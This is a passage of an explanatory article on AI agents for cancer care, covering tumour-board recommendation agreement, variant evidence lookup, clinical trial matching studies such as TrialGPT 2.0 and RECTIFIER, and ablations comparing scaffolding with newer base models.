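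HemaGuide agreed with the board in 454 of 555 cases (81.8%) from a second hospital, in Munich. It also ran silently for a month in Heidelberg, producing each proposal the day before the board met, and matched 53 of 64 decisions (82.8%, 95% interval roughly 72% to 90%). Agreement meant at least 8 points out of 10 for the drugs, the aim of treatment and the adjustments for the patient. About half of the disagreements concerned a different regimen that guidelines also supported. HemaGuide's output included an invented drug, fact or treatment history in two of 664 evaluated cases.

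The Munich test excluded 22 patients whom the board had enrolled in trials, so the figure mostly covers choices among available treatments. Both hospitals are also large German centres with similar access to drugs.

General chatbots without such an architecture have agreed with boards less often. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded study of 106 patients in Hyderabad, in which ChatGPT agreed fully with the board on 54.7% of the main questions and disagreed completely on 12.3%. Agreement was highest on the aim of treatment, such as cure or relief of symptoms, and much lower on the choice of drugs. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards* found 56.1% agreement for GPT-4o, which had more trouble with complex cases where the cancer had spread. Smaller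 models that run on a hospital's own computers did worse still on drug choice. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two of them on 17 patients; one named the board's first-line therapy for 6 patients and the other for 7. One model improved a recommendation by pointing out a missing follow-up examination.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, since each study defined agreement differently and used different patients. The models' errors may matter more than their agreement rates. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* found that several families of models proposed too many next steps and tended towards aggressive treatment. In one case, the board had planned only to monitor a patient without symptoms, but a model described cancer that had resisted treatment and spread to the brain.

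Agreement with a tumour board is also an imperfect measure because boards disagree with one another. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* notes that studies have found disagreement ranging from a few percent to about half, depending on the comparison. BEACON, a study listed on TrialX, will give the same invented cases to the models and to two independent boards for each type of cancer. Its results will show how often the two boards agree, but the researchers don't expect to finish until March 2027.

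Some studies grade the proposals instead. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), two outside oncologists rated GPT-5-Thinking's recommendations for 100 consecutive lung cancer patients above the tumour board's. The model averaged 4.90 out of 5 and the board 4.14 for the first 50 patients. For the other 50, whose board knew about the comparison, the scores were 4.79 and 4.34. However, the model's score averaged three grades, for scans, tissue tests and treatment, while the board received one overall grade. In the second group, the model scored 4.46 for treatment alone, close to the board's 4.34. The model also worked from reports that the hospital's radiologists and pathologists had already written, so the study doesn't show that it could replace their part of the work.

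### When the lookup finds no graded entry

Suppose Tomas's sequencing report also lists a rare mutation with no entry in OncoKB. The missing entry doesn't mean the mutation is harmless. Perhaps nobody has studied it, the studies conflict, or the curators haven't reached it yet. OncoKB's *Data Release v5.0* (2025) added an "Insufficient Evidence" category for genes whose role in cancer has weak or conflicting support, which helps separate some of these possibilities. An agent should report an empty result as unknown and check that it entered the variant and the cancer type correctly.

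HemaGuide then uses a published points system to assess whether the mutation helps to drive the cancer. The system combines evidence such as how common the variant is in the population and what it probably does to the protein. HemaGuide agreed with the reference classification on 56 of 70 variants and never called a cancer-driving variant benign. All 70 were changes to a single building block of a protein, so the test doesn't cover fused genes or extra gene copies.

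Even if the mutation drives the cancer, a drug that targets it may not work. The evidence may be an experiment like one in *Organizing knowledge to enable personalization of medicine in cancer*, in which breast cancer cells with a certain mutation in the gene PIK3CA were more sensitive to the drug CH5132799 than cells without it. That result doesn't show whether a patient could tolerate an effective dose, or whether a bowel tumour with other mutations would respond the same way. Case reports describe real patients, but doctors are more likely to publish a striking recovery than a failure, so three published successes may come from thirty attempts.

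Some scales do rank such evidence. The one that Scheiter and colleagues used puts case reports at the bottom of its clinical tiers, followed by laboratory evidence and finally a biological rationale without clinical data. CIViC, an open database of cancer variants, records individual findings from published papers, and *CIViC MCP* describes a way for LLMs to query it. But a rank doesn't give Tomas's chance of responding or settle whether one case report in bowel cancer should count for more than a consistent set of experiments. The board has to weigh the evidence against the side effects, his health and whether he could join a trial instead. Researchers face a broader form of this problem when they judge whether a finding could become a therapy at all.

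If HemaGuide finds no sufficiently similar past case, it falls back on the plain LLM and warns the user that no evidence supports the answer. The warning is useful because, in an experiment with 15 cases, the plain LLM matched the board in none, while the full agent matched it in 13. Zoller and colleagues haven't systematically tested how HemaGuide behaves when its confidence is low.

Models can also hide doubt by forcing a case into a yes or a no. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, checked treatment proposals for 500 invented lung cancer patients. In 60 cases, the drug suited the mutation but the patient was very frail or had already had many treatments, so the correct label was "partially supported". Across eight set-ups, the models missed that label in 83% to 100% of these cases. With a checklist, GPT-4o labelled 31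 of the 60 proposals supported and 29 unsupported. The models approved a truly unsupported drug at most 2.2% of the time.

A program with fixed rules missed the middle label in only 6.7% of cases, but the same team had written both the rules and the cases. The doubt in those cases also concerned the patient's condition rather than thin evidence for the drug, and thin evidence is harder to write rules for. When two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases, they disagreed mainly over whether there was enough information to decide and whether a better treatment was available.

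## Matching patients to clinical trials

If Tomas's board decides that an experimental drug is his best option, he will usually have to join a clinical trial to get it. Someone has to find one that is recruiting, that he can travel to and that will accept him. More than 25,000 active trials have sites in the United States. Each has its own inclusion criteria, which a patient must meet, and exclusion criteria, which rule a patient out. Fewer than one in ten adults with cancer join a treatment trial, and about a fifth of trials close early, often because too few patients enrol, according to *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025).

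TrialGPT is a trial-matching system from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a redesigned version, TrialGPT 2.0, on real patients. Both versions are fixed pipelines.

### How TrialGPT finds and ranks trials

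Matching takes five steps.

1. Define the list. Staff decide which trials the software may suggest, such as those open at one hospital or all trials for one cancer.
2. Shortlist by search. If the list is long, a search engine picks the trials most likely to be relevant.
3. Check the entry criteria. An LLM compares the patient's notes with the criteria of each remaining trial.
4. Rank. The software turns the comparison into a score and sorts the trials.
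5. Decide. A clinician reads the top of the list and chooses which trials, if any, to raise with the patient.

An LLM could read every trial in the country for Tomas, but that would be slow and expensive, so the original TrialGPT searches first. The LLM turns his summary into up to 32 search phrases, with the most important first. Two search engines look up each phrase. One matches words, and the other matches meaning, so it can connect "bowel cancer" with "colorectal carcinoma". A trial's search score is the sum, over both engines and all the phrases, of

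1 / (i × (r + 20)),

where i is the phrase's position in the list and r is the trial's rank in that engine's results. A trial that both engines rank first for the most important phrase gains 2/21, or about 0.095. Ranking first for the tenth phrase adds only a tenth as much.

When GPT-4 wrote the search phrases, the search had to return only 5.5% of the trials to include 90% of the relevant ones. The top 500 results contained 86% of the relevant trials, compared with 50% when the researchers searched with the patient's unedited notes. The LLM reads the criteria only of trials that the search returns, so a trial that the search misses can't be matched to the patient.

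In *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching*, Leach, Klusty and colleagues (2025) at the University of Kentucky searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, for each patient's exact diagnosis. They got few results, because the registry matches keywords and a trial may list the same disease under another name. Adding synonyms raised the number of candidate trials about tenfold, to an average of 950 per patient. The team had tested its system only on 30 invented patient records.

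#### Checking the criteria

For each criterion, the original TrialGPT writes a short explanation, points to the relevant sentences in the notes and picks a label. For an inclusion criterion, the labels are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". Exclusion criteria have a similar set, in which "excluded" means the criterion rules the patient out. Three physicians checked 1,015 of these labels, and 87.3% were correct. The physicians' own accuracy was 88.7% to 90.0%, measured against the answers they later agreed on.

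Those labels covered 105 pairs of a patient and a trial, or about ten criteria per trial. If errors were independent, TrialGPT would get all ten right for about a quarter of trials (0.873^10 ≈ 0.26), and a physician who was right 90% of the time would do so for about a third. Many of the errors are harmless, though. On exclusion criteria, TrialGPT mostly confused "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable", none of which rules the patient out. It caught every exclusion criterion that did rule a patient out. A more troublesome error was asking for more information when the notes already implied the answer. This accounted for 8 of the 26 predictions that the physicians marked as plainly incorrect.

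TrialGPT 2.0 reads all of a trial's criteria together and gives one assessment of the whole trial. This made it about three times as fast as the original on public test sets, and it ranked trials somewhat better. An assessment for Tomas might look like this:

| Part of the assessment | Example |
|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Bowel cancer with KRAS G12C; has already had chemotherapy |
| Conflicts | None found |
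| Missing information | No liver blood tests from the past month |
| Fit score (0 to 100) | 93 |
| Confidence (0 to 1) | 0.7 |

The software labels a trial "Highly Recommended" if its fit score is above 90, "Possible Match" from 80 to 90 and "Low Fit" below 80. A clear conflict lowers the fit score. If the notes lack facts that a clinic could get during screening, such as Tomas's blood tests, the software lowers its confidence instead. A system that treated every gap in the notes as a conflict would reject many patients who only needed another test.

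Fang and colleagues checked that the fit and confidence scores work as intended. When they edited a suitable patient's notes so that one fact conflicted with the trial, the fit score fell sharply. When they deleted facts that the trial's criteria depended on, the confidence score fell, while deleting irrelevant facts barely changed it. This test doesn't show that high-confidence suggestions are right more often.

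#### The local matching policy

Each site also gives TrialGPT 2.0 a matching policy, written with clinicians' help, that describes which suitable trials to put first. A tumour board might favour trials that target the patient's mutation and rank treatment trials above registries, which only collect data. Under the policies of a tumour board in Illinois and a bile duct cancer charity, the software counts how many treatments a patient has already had. The policy for the NIH's patient phone line requires only rough sorting, since the notes there average 22 words. A policy can change the order of trials but can't override an explicit entry criterion.

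Fang and colleagues used clinicians' feedback to refine the policies for past cases, but never used feedback on the case they were scoring. The results therefore come from a system that people had adjusted to each site, and a new hospital would have to do similar work to expect similar results.

### Eligible trials and recommended trials

A patient is eligible for a trial if they meet its entry criteria. A clinician recommends a trial if the patient appears eligible and the trial is worth pursuing for them now. Someone with advanced cancer may be eligible for dozens of trials, most of which would do little for them. The public test sets for the original TrialGPT mainly measured eligibility, using 183 invented patients.

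Suppose Tomas's hospital has a list of 40 trials, and the software shows his oncologist its top five.

| Rank | Trial | Oncologist's label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approved drug pair for his mutation, with or without a third drug | Recommended | He gets the approved treatment either way |
| 2 | A new type of liver scan | Eligible, not recommended | He needs treatment, and this trial only tests a scan |
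| 3 | A new chemotherapy for any solid tumour | Eligible, not recommended | The approved pair is a better option |
| 4 | A new drug against KRAS G12C for any solid tumour | Recommended | It targets his mutation, and a nearby hospital runs it |
| 5 | A drug against KRAS G12C in lung cancer | Ineligible | He has bowel cancer |

Precision is the share of suggestions that are good. Tomas is eligible for four of the five suggested trials, so eligible precision is 80%, but only two are worth pursuing, so recommended precision is 40%. Recall is the share of all good trials that the software found. To measure it, the oncologist has to read the other 35 trials too. If she would have recommended two of those, the software found two out of four, and recall is 50%. Hit rate is the share of patients whose list contains at least one recommended trial. Tomas counts as a hit, and if eight of nine other patients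 do too, the hit rate is 90%.

A trial-matching system can have a high hit rate but low recall. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, NIH-TrialBench, from 126 invented patients, each written by a trial investigator to suit one particular trial. On average across the contributing institutes, TrialGPT 2.0's top ten contained a recommended trial for 95% of these patients but the intended trial for only 70%. The original TrialGPT found the intended trial for 54%, and general chatbots found it less often.

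### 288 past cases in five settings

Fang and colleagues first ran TrialGPT 2.0 on the notes of 288 past patients from five places, each with its own list of trials.

| Setting | Cases | Average words per case | Trials on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH patient phone line | 19 | 22 | 1,373 |
| Cholangiocarcinoma Foundation, a bile duct cancer charity | 10 | 33 | 649 |
| University of Illinois tumour board | 15 | 194 | 1,871 |
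| Radiation oncology, University of Pittsburgh Medical Center | 144 | 987 | 17 |
| National Cancer Institute | 100 | 325 | 9 |

In the first four settings, which had 188 cases, clinicians read up to ten trials per patient that the software had labelled "Highly Recommended". They thought at least one trial was worth recommending for 91% of patients, and that the top-ranked trial was worth recommending for 88%. Recommended precision across the top ten was 0.83, and eligible precision was 0.87.

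The 91% hit rate is weak evidence of how well the software searches a list of 1,871 trials, because more than three-quarters of the 188 patients came from Pittsburgh, where staff had already narrowed the list to 17 radiation trials. The clinicians also judged only the trials the software had chosen, so a patient counted as a hit even if the software had missed a better trial. Fang and colleagues warn against reading the hit rate as recall.

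*TrialMatchAI* (2025) describes a separate system and uses a stricter test, comparing the system's rankings with trial assignments that doctors had already made without its influence. All the patients had cancer that had spread. The system ranked at least one of a patient's assigned trials in its top five for 84.6% of patients and in its top twenty for 92.3%. Because a suitable trial existed for every patient, the test doesn't show how the system behaves when there is none.

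#### Screening time at the National Cancer Institute

The National Cancer Institute's list had only nine trials, so clinicians could judge all 900 patient-trial pairs. TrialGPT 2.0 agreed with their consensus on 89.0% of pairs. A program that rejected every trial would have agreed on 80%, since the consensus put 723 pairs in the lowest category. TrialGPT 2.0 correctly classified 103 of the 118 pairs in the top category but only 27 of the 59 in the middle one, where the answer usually depended on missing information.

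Two clinicians then reviewed all the pairs, each using TrialGPT 2.0 for half of the patients and working without it for the other half. Their agreement with the consensus was nearly the same with the software (94.0%) as without it (94.2%). This comparison favours the clinicians over the software, because their own labels went into the consensus. With the software, they made 5 gross errors, such as putting an unsuitable trial in the top category or a suitable one in the lowest, compared with 16 without it.

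Average screening time per patient fell 55%, from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds. That covers only the time clinicians spent deciding on the nine trials, not the time they spent reading the patient's file. If reading the file took five minutes, the total would fall about 17%, from about 7.2 minutes to 6.0. In a questionnaire on TrialGPT 2.0, thirteen clinical reviewers gave one of their lowest ratings, 3.85 out of 5, to the statement that it reduced their review time.

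Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues reported a much larger time saving in a prospective study of another system with 3,804 patients. According to the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, the median screening time was about 120 minutes manually and about 30 minutes with the system, including the clinician's review. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of the system's 23,912 suggested matches (about 75%). Loaiza-Bonilla co-founded Massive Bio, a trial-matching company, and discusses the technology in OncLive's *Can AI Fix Clinical Trial Access in Oncology?* (2026).

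### The Illinois tumour board

From February to July 2026, Fang and colleagues followed 27 cases as they came to the precision oncology tumour board at the University of Illinois Cancer Center in Chicago. Clinicians searched for trials in their usual way, while TrialGPT 2.0 searched separately, using the same case summaries and a list of trials that the team updated every week. The board then reviewed both sets of candidate trials together and chose which to recommend.

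The usual search led to at least one final recommendation for 11 patients. Adding TrialGPT 2.0's suggestions raised that number to 21. The board chose nothing from either source for the other six.

| Who found the trial | Final recommendations |
|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 only | 37 |
| Both | 8 |
| Clinicians' usual search only | 9 |
| Total | 54 |

TrialGPT 2.0 found 45 of the 54 recommended trials, and the clinicians' search found 17. This is the best evidence so far that the software is useful, because the specialists were making decisions about current patients and it found trials that they wanted but had missed.

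The study is small, however. Ten of 27 patients (37%) gained a first recommendation, with a 95% interval from about a fifth to more than half. Fang and colleagues don't describe hiding from the board which list a trial came from, so the members' opinion of the software could have affected their choices. The comparison also doesn't show what the clinicians would have found with more time. The 45 out of 54 doesn't fully measure recall, since it leaves out any good trial that neither search found.

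#### Reading 7.5 suggestions for each one chosen

TrialGPT 2.0 suggested 339 trials for the 27 patients, an average of 12.6 each. The clinicians labelled 45 of them recommended, 282 eligible but not recommended, and 12 ineligible. They therefore read about 7.5 suggestions for each trial they recommended (339 ÷ 45) and about nine for each trial their own search had missed (339 ÷ 37).

At the National Cancer Institute, clinicians using the software spent about 6.5 seconds on each trial, but they judged the same nine trials for every patient. At that speed, 12 or 13 suggestions would take less than a minute and a half. Unfamiliar trials from a list of almost 1,900 would take much longer to judge, and the Illinois study did not report reading time. A board that discusses four or five patients a month could probably manage the reading, but a busy clinic might not.

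Recommended precision was 13% in Illinois (45 of 339), compared with 83% on past cases. In Illinois, 96% of the software's suggestions were trials that the patient could plausibly have joined, so the gap wasn't caused by worse eligibility checking. Four differences between the studies help explain it.

- **The meaning of "recommended".** On past cases, clinicians used the label for any trial that was advisable to consider. In Illinois, it meant that the board had picked the trial for its final list. A board that sees six reasonable trials may pick two, and the other four then count against the software.
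- **The length of the lists.** Clinicians reviewed 440 suggestions for the 188 past patients, or about 2.3 each, and all of them had fit scores above 90. The Illinois lists were more than five times as long.
- **The patients and trials.** Most of the past cases came from the Pittsburgh clinic with its 17 preselected trials. In Illinois, the software searched a list that staff had built mainly by location.
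- **The averaging.** The figure for past cases is an average over patients, so a patient with a single good suggestion counts as 100%. If one patient has one good trial out of one and another has one out of nine, the average over patients is 56%, but only 20% of the suggestions are good. The Illinois figure pools all the suggestions.

A hospital that wants to use TrialGPT 2.0 in a tumour board should expect about 13%, because the study behind that figure matches how the board would use it. Even a figure that low may be acceptable, since for a patient with no other options, finding one trial may well be worth reading a dozen descriptions.

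Clinicians' reasons for passing over eligible trials show why this part is hard for the software. Some patients were too frail for an intensive treatment. For others, standard care or a more specific drug was the better choice, or the evidence linking the mutation to the drug was thin. In some cases, the board's question was about diagnosis, so a treatment trial didn't help. Much of this judgement goes beyond a trial's entry criteria, and a local policy can supply only some of it.

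### Three cases of reading the criteria too literally

For three of the 27 patients, every final recommendation came from the clinicians' usual search. Fang and colleagues found that TrialGPT 2.0 had applied the entry criteria literally in these cases.

TrialGPT 2.0 ruled one patient out of a trial for people with previously untreated lung cancer because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. But doctors had given that chemotherapy when they mistook the lung tumours for the spread of a different cancer. The lung cancer itself was effectively untreated, and the clinicians kept the trial as an option. The record was accurate, but the software clearly erred by not working out what the chemotherapy had been for.

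In another case, a trial targeted the patient's biomarker but required that the cancer had grown during treatment with a particular drug, with no other treatment since. The patient had since received another treatment. TrialGPT 2.0 rejected the trial, but the clinicians kept it as a reasonable option. The last patient had severe illnesses, including advanced dementia, and was in poor general condition. TrialGPT 2.0 ranked the relevant trials low, but the clinicians thought they were worth discussing.

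It's less obvious that the software was wrong about these two patients. A trial's investigators have to follow its protocol, and they might have turned both patients away for the reasons TrialGPT 2.0 gave. Someone with advanced dementia may also be unable to consent. The study didn't record whether any of the trials accepted the patients, so it's unclear whether the clinicians used good judgement or were too hopeful.

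Clinicians should be able to see which trials the software rejects for a single reason, and what that reason is. TrialGPT 2.0 already lists conflicts separately, so a reviewer who sees "previous chemotherapy" can check what it was for. The Kentucky system also has a category for patients who could become eligible later, which would help someone who needs to finish one treatment before starting another.

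A stronger base model might also avoid the chemotherapy mistake. TrialGPT 2.0 ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Fang and colleagues tried newer models on public test sets and found a similar overall pattern of results, but they did not rerun the tumour-board cases with those models.

### From a recommendation to a place in a trial

Fang and colleagues did not measure how many patients heard about a trial, went for screening, agreed to take part or enrolled after the board made its recommendations, or whether anyone's health improved. These numbers could be much smaller than the number of recommendations. At the Regensburg tumour board described earlier, doctors carried out 100 of 329 recommended therapies. If the same share applied in Chicago, about three of the ten additional patients with a recommendation would start treatment in a trial.

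Two independent randomised trials did measure enrolment, with different results. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a test of RECTIFIER, an LLM tool that works in the opposite direction from TrialGPT, starting with one trial and searching many patients' records for people who could join. The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by staff alone or by RECTIFIER followed by a short staff review. Over the same period, the AI-assisted process found 458 eligible patients and the manual one found 284. Staff then phoned the eligible patients without knowing which group they were in, and 35 enrolled from the AI group and 19 from the other.

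Enrolment nearly doubled with RECTIFIER, but the numbers are small. If the two groups were the same size, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of enrolments runs from just above 1 to about 3. RECTIFIER's advantage came from screening more records in the same time. The eligible patients it found were about as likely to enrol as those the staff found (7.6% against 6.7%). Three of the researchers report owning shares in the company AIwithCare.

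Mazor and colleagues found no such gain at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Their software read the scan reports of cancer patients and flagged those whose disease was getting worse and who would probably need a new treatment soon. It emailed each flagged patient's doctor a list of trials that matched the tumour's mutations. The study randomised 20,707 patients. Of those whose doctors could receive these emails, 2.20% enrolled in a trial, compared with 2.03% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

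Most patients never had an email sent about them, which would hide a small effect. But among the 2,127 patients whom the software flagged as ready for a trial, enrolment was 18.1% in the email group and 18.5% in the other group. Poor matches don't seem to explain the result either. For half of the email group, a research assistant checked each case first and held back 23% of the emails, for reasons such as uncontrolled brain tumours. Patients in this half were no more likely to enrol than those whose doctors got unchecked emails.

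Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, argue that finding a suitable trial is no longer the main obstacle. They run trials and build matching software at a cancer centre in Jerusalem. In their experience, the consent discussion alone takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients may live too far away, fear being assigned to the comparison group or prefer a proven treatment. A match is also useful only when the patient is about to change treatment. Yaacov and colleagues propose that software should check travel and appointments, prepare the referral and help explain the trial to the patient.

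The Dana-Farber result supports this view, but the RECTIFIER trial shows that finding patients can still be the obstacle in some places. The results probably differ because of what happened after patients were identified. In RECTIFIER, a heart failure study, staff phoned every eligible patient about one trial. At Dana-Farber, a busy oncologist had to open an email, choose among several trials and raise one with the patient. Doctors there also already knew a lot about trials. The Illinois board falls between the two. Its members see the suggestions at a useful time, while they are discussing the patient's options, but someone still has to make the referral.

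A different tool with a similar name, TrialMatch, is now reaching clinics. Mednet, an online community for oncologists, built it with a $2 million contract from the National Cancer Institute. In August, SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials, announced that it was starting a study of whether the tool makes it easier for doctors to find trials for their patients (SWOG, *TrialMatch*, 2026). The institute's director presented the tool publicly a month later, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI launches AI tool to help match patients to clinical trials* (2026). Given the Dana-Farber result, the study would be much more useful if it also counted how many of those patients enrol.

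## What the built workflow adds to a strong general model

Most of the agents described so far combine an older general model with prescribed steps and tools, which engineers often call scaffolding, and sometimes extra medical training. A hospital could instead connect a current general model to its records and ask it the same questions. To judge whether that would work as well, the hospital needs to know how much of an agent's score came from the base model, and an overall score doesn't show that.

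### Removing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how the score changes. Suppose the designers of Ruth's metformin agent test it on 100 past patients. They run the full agent, then run it without its instruction to look for a newer blood result when the latest eGFR is old. For the third run, they restore the instruction and cut off access to the patient's record. They repeat all three runs with a newer base model and get these hypothetical results.

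| Version of the agent | Correct answers, older model | Correct answers, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 90 | 94 |
| No instruction to look for newer results | 70 | 93 |
| No access to the record | 25 | 25 |

The instruction adds 20 correct answers with the older model but only one with the newer model, which looks for a recent result even without the instruction. Access to the record adds at least 65 correct answers with either model. Without the record, both models can only advise testing the kidneys first, which is the right answer for 25 patients.

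If the designers had tested only the older model, they would have concluded that the instruction was essential. An ablation can also make a part seem less useful than it is. If a calculator and a final check catch the same mistakes, removing either one alone has little effect.

### AMIE on an older and a newer Gemini

According to the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper on AMIE, a referee couldn't tell whether its skill at managing disease came from the base model or the medical scaffolding, and asked for ablations. The final paper, Liévin and colleagues' *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, includes one. Google's researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same model after extra medical training, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each model with a plain prompt, with each of two additions, and with both. The first addition makes the dialogue agent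 plan, draft and revise every message, and the second is another agent that writes the management plan from guidelines.

Each of the 12 versions worked through the main study's 100 three-visit cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient and then graded each version's 300 visits. The table shows the share of visits that Gemini graded favourably, from Liévin and colleagues' supplement.

| What the grader judged | 1.5 Flash, plain prompt | 1.5 Flash, both additions | 2.5 Flash, plain prompt | 2.5 Flash, both additions |
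|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about family history | 64% | 85% | 95% | 97% |
| Monitoring and adjusting treatment | 67% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Checking that the patient understood | 63% | 77% | 89% | 96% |
| Appropriateness of the management plan | 78% | 79% | 95% | 94% |

The scaffolding raised the older model's conversation scores by about 15 to 20 percentage points and those of the newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 2 to 7. The newer model with a plain prompt did better on all four measures than the older one with full scaffolding. Liévin and colleagues report "little to no improvement" from the scaffolding on the newer model. This slightly understates the gain, because the share of visits that fell short on checking understanding dropped from 11% to 4%. But a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve, so this test can't reveal much benefit.

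Most of the older model's gain came from planning and revising each message. That step alone raised its score for monitoring treatment from 67% to 82%, and the second agent then added less than half a point. The extra medical training raised the older model's score for asking about family history from 64% to 82%, but lowered its score for appropriate plans from 78% to 70%. The version that competed with the physicians, which had the training and both additions, scored 72% for its plans, compared with 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plain prompt. Google's researchers kept the trained model because they considered good conversation crucial in consultations with patient actors.

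Gemini 2.5 Flash produced these grades, and in a third of the versions it was grading its own conversations. Language models tend to favour their own writing. The grades also left out the criteria about following guidelines, which is the second agent's main job. In a separate test on 20 other cases, that agent's plans were better when it had guidelines to read, as graded by another Gemini model. The ablation is therefore good evidence that a newer model needs less help to conduct a consultation, but weak evidence that it would follow British guidelines without the second agent.

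Drug knowledge shows a similar pattern. On the RxQA questions drawn from American drug labels, having the right label raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 48% to 69%, GPT-5's from 72% to 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 73% to 75%. The gain for Gemini 1.5 Flash is probably exaggerated, because the researchers had picked questions that it got wrong without the label. The full AMIE scored 72%, close to the general models. However, the researchers gave the general models the right label, while AMIE had to find it, as a doctor's software would.

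### Giving GPT-5 the tools of ATHENA-R1

The study of ATHENA-R1, the treatment agent with 212 tools, suggests the opposite. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same 456 treatment cases in three ways. It chose correctly in 72.2% of cases with no tools, in 66.9% when tools were optional, and in 70.2% when it had to call one every time. When tools were optional, it called one in only 1% of cases.

The tools' output can't explain most of that drop, because one percent of the cases is about five and GPT-5 got about 24 fewer right. The tool descriptions in the prompt may have made its answers worse, or its answers may vary that much from one run to the next.

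Gao and colleagues conclude that access to tools isn't enough and that a model also has to learn what to look up. Their results for small models support this conclusion. ToolACE-8B and WattTool-8B, which were built for general tool use, scored 13.4% and 5.9% with the same library. ATHENA-R1's training nearly doubled the score of its base model, Qwen3-8B.

Training the same small model has worked less well elsewhere. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes tests in a simulated hospital record system, with tasks such as finding a patient's record number or ordering potassium. Qwen3-8B completed 16.6% of tasks before training and 34.1% after learning from worked examples. GPT-5.5 completed 77.3% of the tasks that required an action and 93.3% of those where the right decision was to do nothing. Training can therefore make a small model competitive at a narrow kind of lookup, but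 a strong general model is a much better starting point for varied work in a record system.

GPT-5.5 could not have completed the action tasks without calling the record system's functions, so Gao and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 ignored its tools is probably weak evidence about newer models. Testing a current model with ATHENA-R1's library on the same cases would settle the question, but nobody has published such a test yet.

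### Finding the right trial

The purpose-built system also did better at trial matching. In Fang and colleagues' benchmark of invented patients, TrialGPT 2.0 listed the intended trial in its top ten for 70% of patients, compared with 43% for ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and 21% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. TrialGPT 2.0 runs on GPT-4.1, which is older than either chatbot's model.

The systems had different access to the trials, however. TrialGPT 2.0 had a stored list of 1,373 trials and assessed every one against the patient's notes. The researchers used the chatbots through their ordinary websites, told them to search the NIH's public trial registry, and asked for ten trial numbers. A chatbot could therefore miss a trial it would have recognised as a match because it never opened it. The comparison fairly reflects what happens when a doctor types a case into a chatbot, but it doesn't show how well the newer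 models would do inside TrialGPT 2.0.

The comparison with the original TrialGPT is more useful for judging the workflow, since both versions worked with the same trials. The redesign raised the result from 54% to 70%. The base model probably doesn't explain the gain, because Fang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main analyses unless otherwise noted.

The chatbots were queried on May 22 and 23, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that later model as state of the art at browsing, which the chatbots needed here, so the gap may now be smaller.

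### Manus and OpenManus

Developers can also build a general-purpose agent system around a model and use it for medicine. A Dresden study, *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026), tested two such systems. Manus is a commercial agent in which separate components plan, carry out and check the work. OpenManus is an open-source system that the researchers ran on Meta's Llama 4 and extended with medical agents. Both could browse the web, write and run code, and edit files.

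| Test | Accuracy the agents reached |
|---|---|
| AgentClinic, cases from examination questions | 60.3% |
| AgentClinic, cases from hospital records | 28.0% |
| AgentClinic, journal cases with images | 29.2% |
| MedAgentsBench, difficult medical questions | 30.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in text | 8.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, questions with images | 15.5% |

The study found modest gains over the plain models, but the agents used more than ten times as many tokens, the word fragments companies charge for, and took more than twice as long. The extra cost and time may not matter for one difficult cancer case, but they would for a phone line that takes thousands of calls. Safeguards inside the agents removed 89.9% of invented statements, so about one in ten still got through.

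How much a tool helps also depends on the model. In *AgentClinic*, the simulated clinic used in three of these tests, a notebook kept from case to case improved Llama 3's results by up to 92% in relative terms. Other models differed sharply in how well they used such tools.

The Dresden accuracy figures are now badly out of date. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the software company Vellum reports 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The questions may not match those in the Dresden study, but that wouldn't explain a gap of about 50 points. The findings on added cost and delay will probably hold for longer, since an agent that makes more calls still uses more computing.

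### Current general models on clinical tasks

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) kept the scaffolding fixed and changed the model, the reverse of the usual ablation. Ten models held 1,200 simulated patient conversations using identical instructions and tools. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same overall scores, between 4.16 and 4.25. Three weaker open models scored much lower, between 3.10 and 3.45, and passed the clinical safety checks only 56% to 80% of the time. The four leading models were weakest at triage, where each passed at least 75% of the checks, while their other scores were close to the maximum.

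*HealthAgentBench* (2026) sets harder tasks with patient data. In one, the agent gets a patient's series of chest X-rays and a report with errors, and must write a corrected report. It can zoom in on the images and compare earlier ones. The best agent, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code running on Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of the tasks. It could also hand parts of a job to subagents without doing worse, so a current model may be able to divide up work that AMIE's designers divided by hand.

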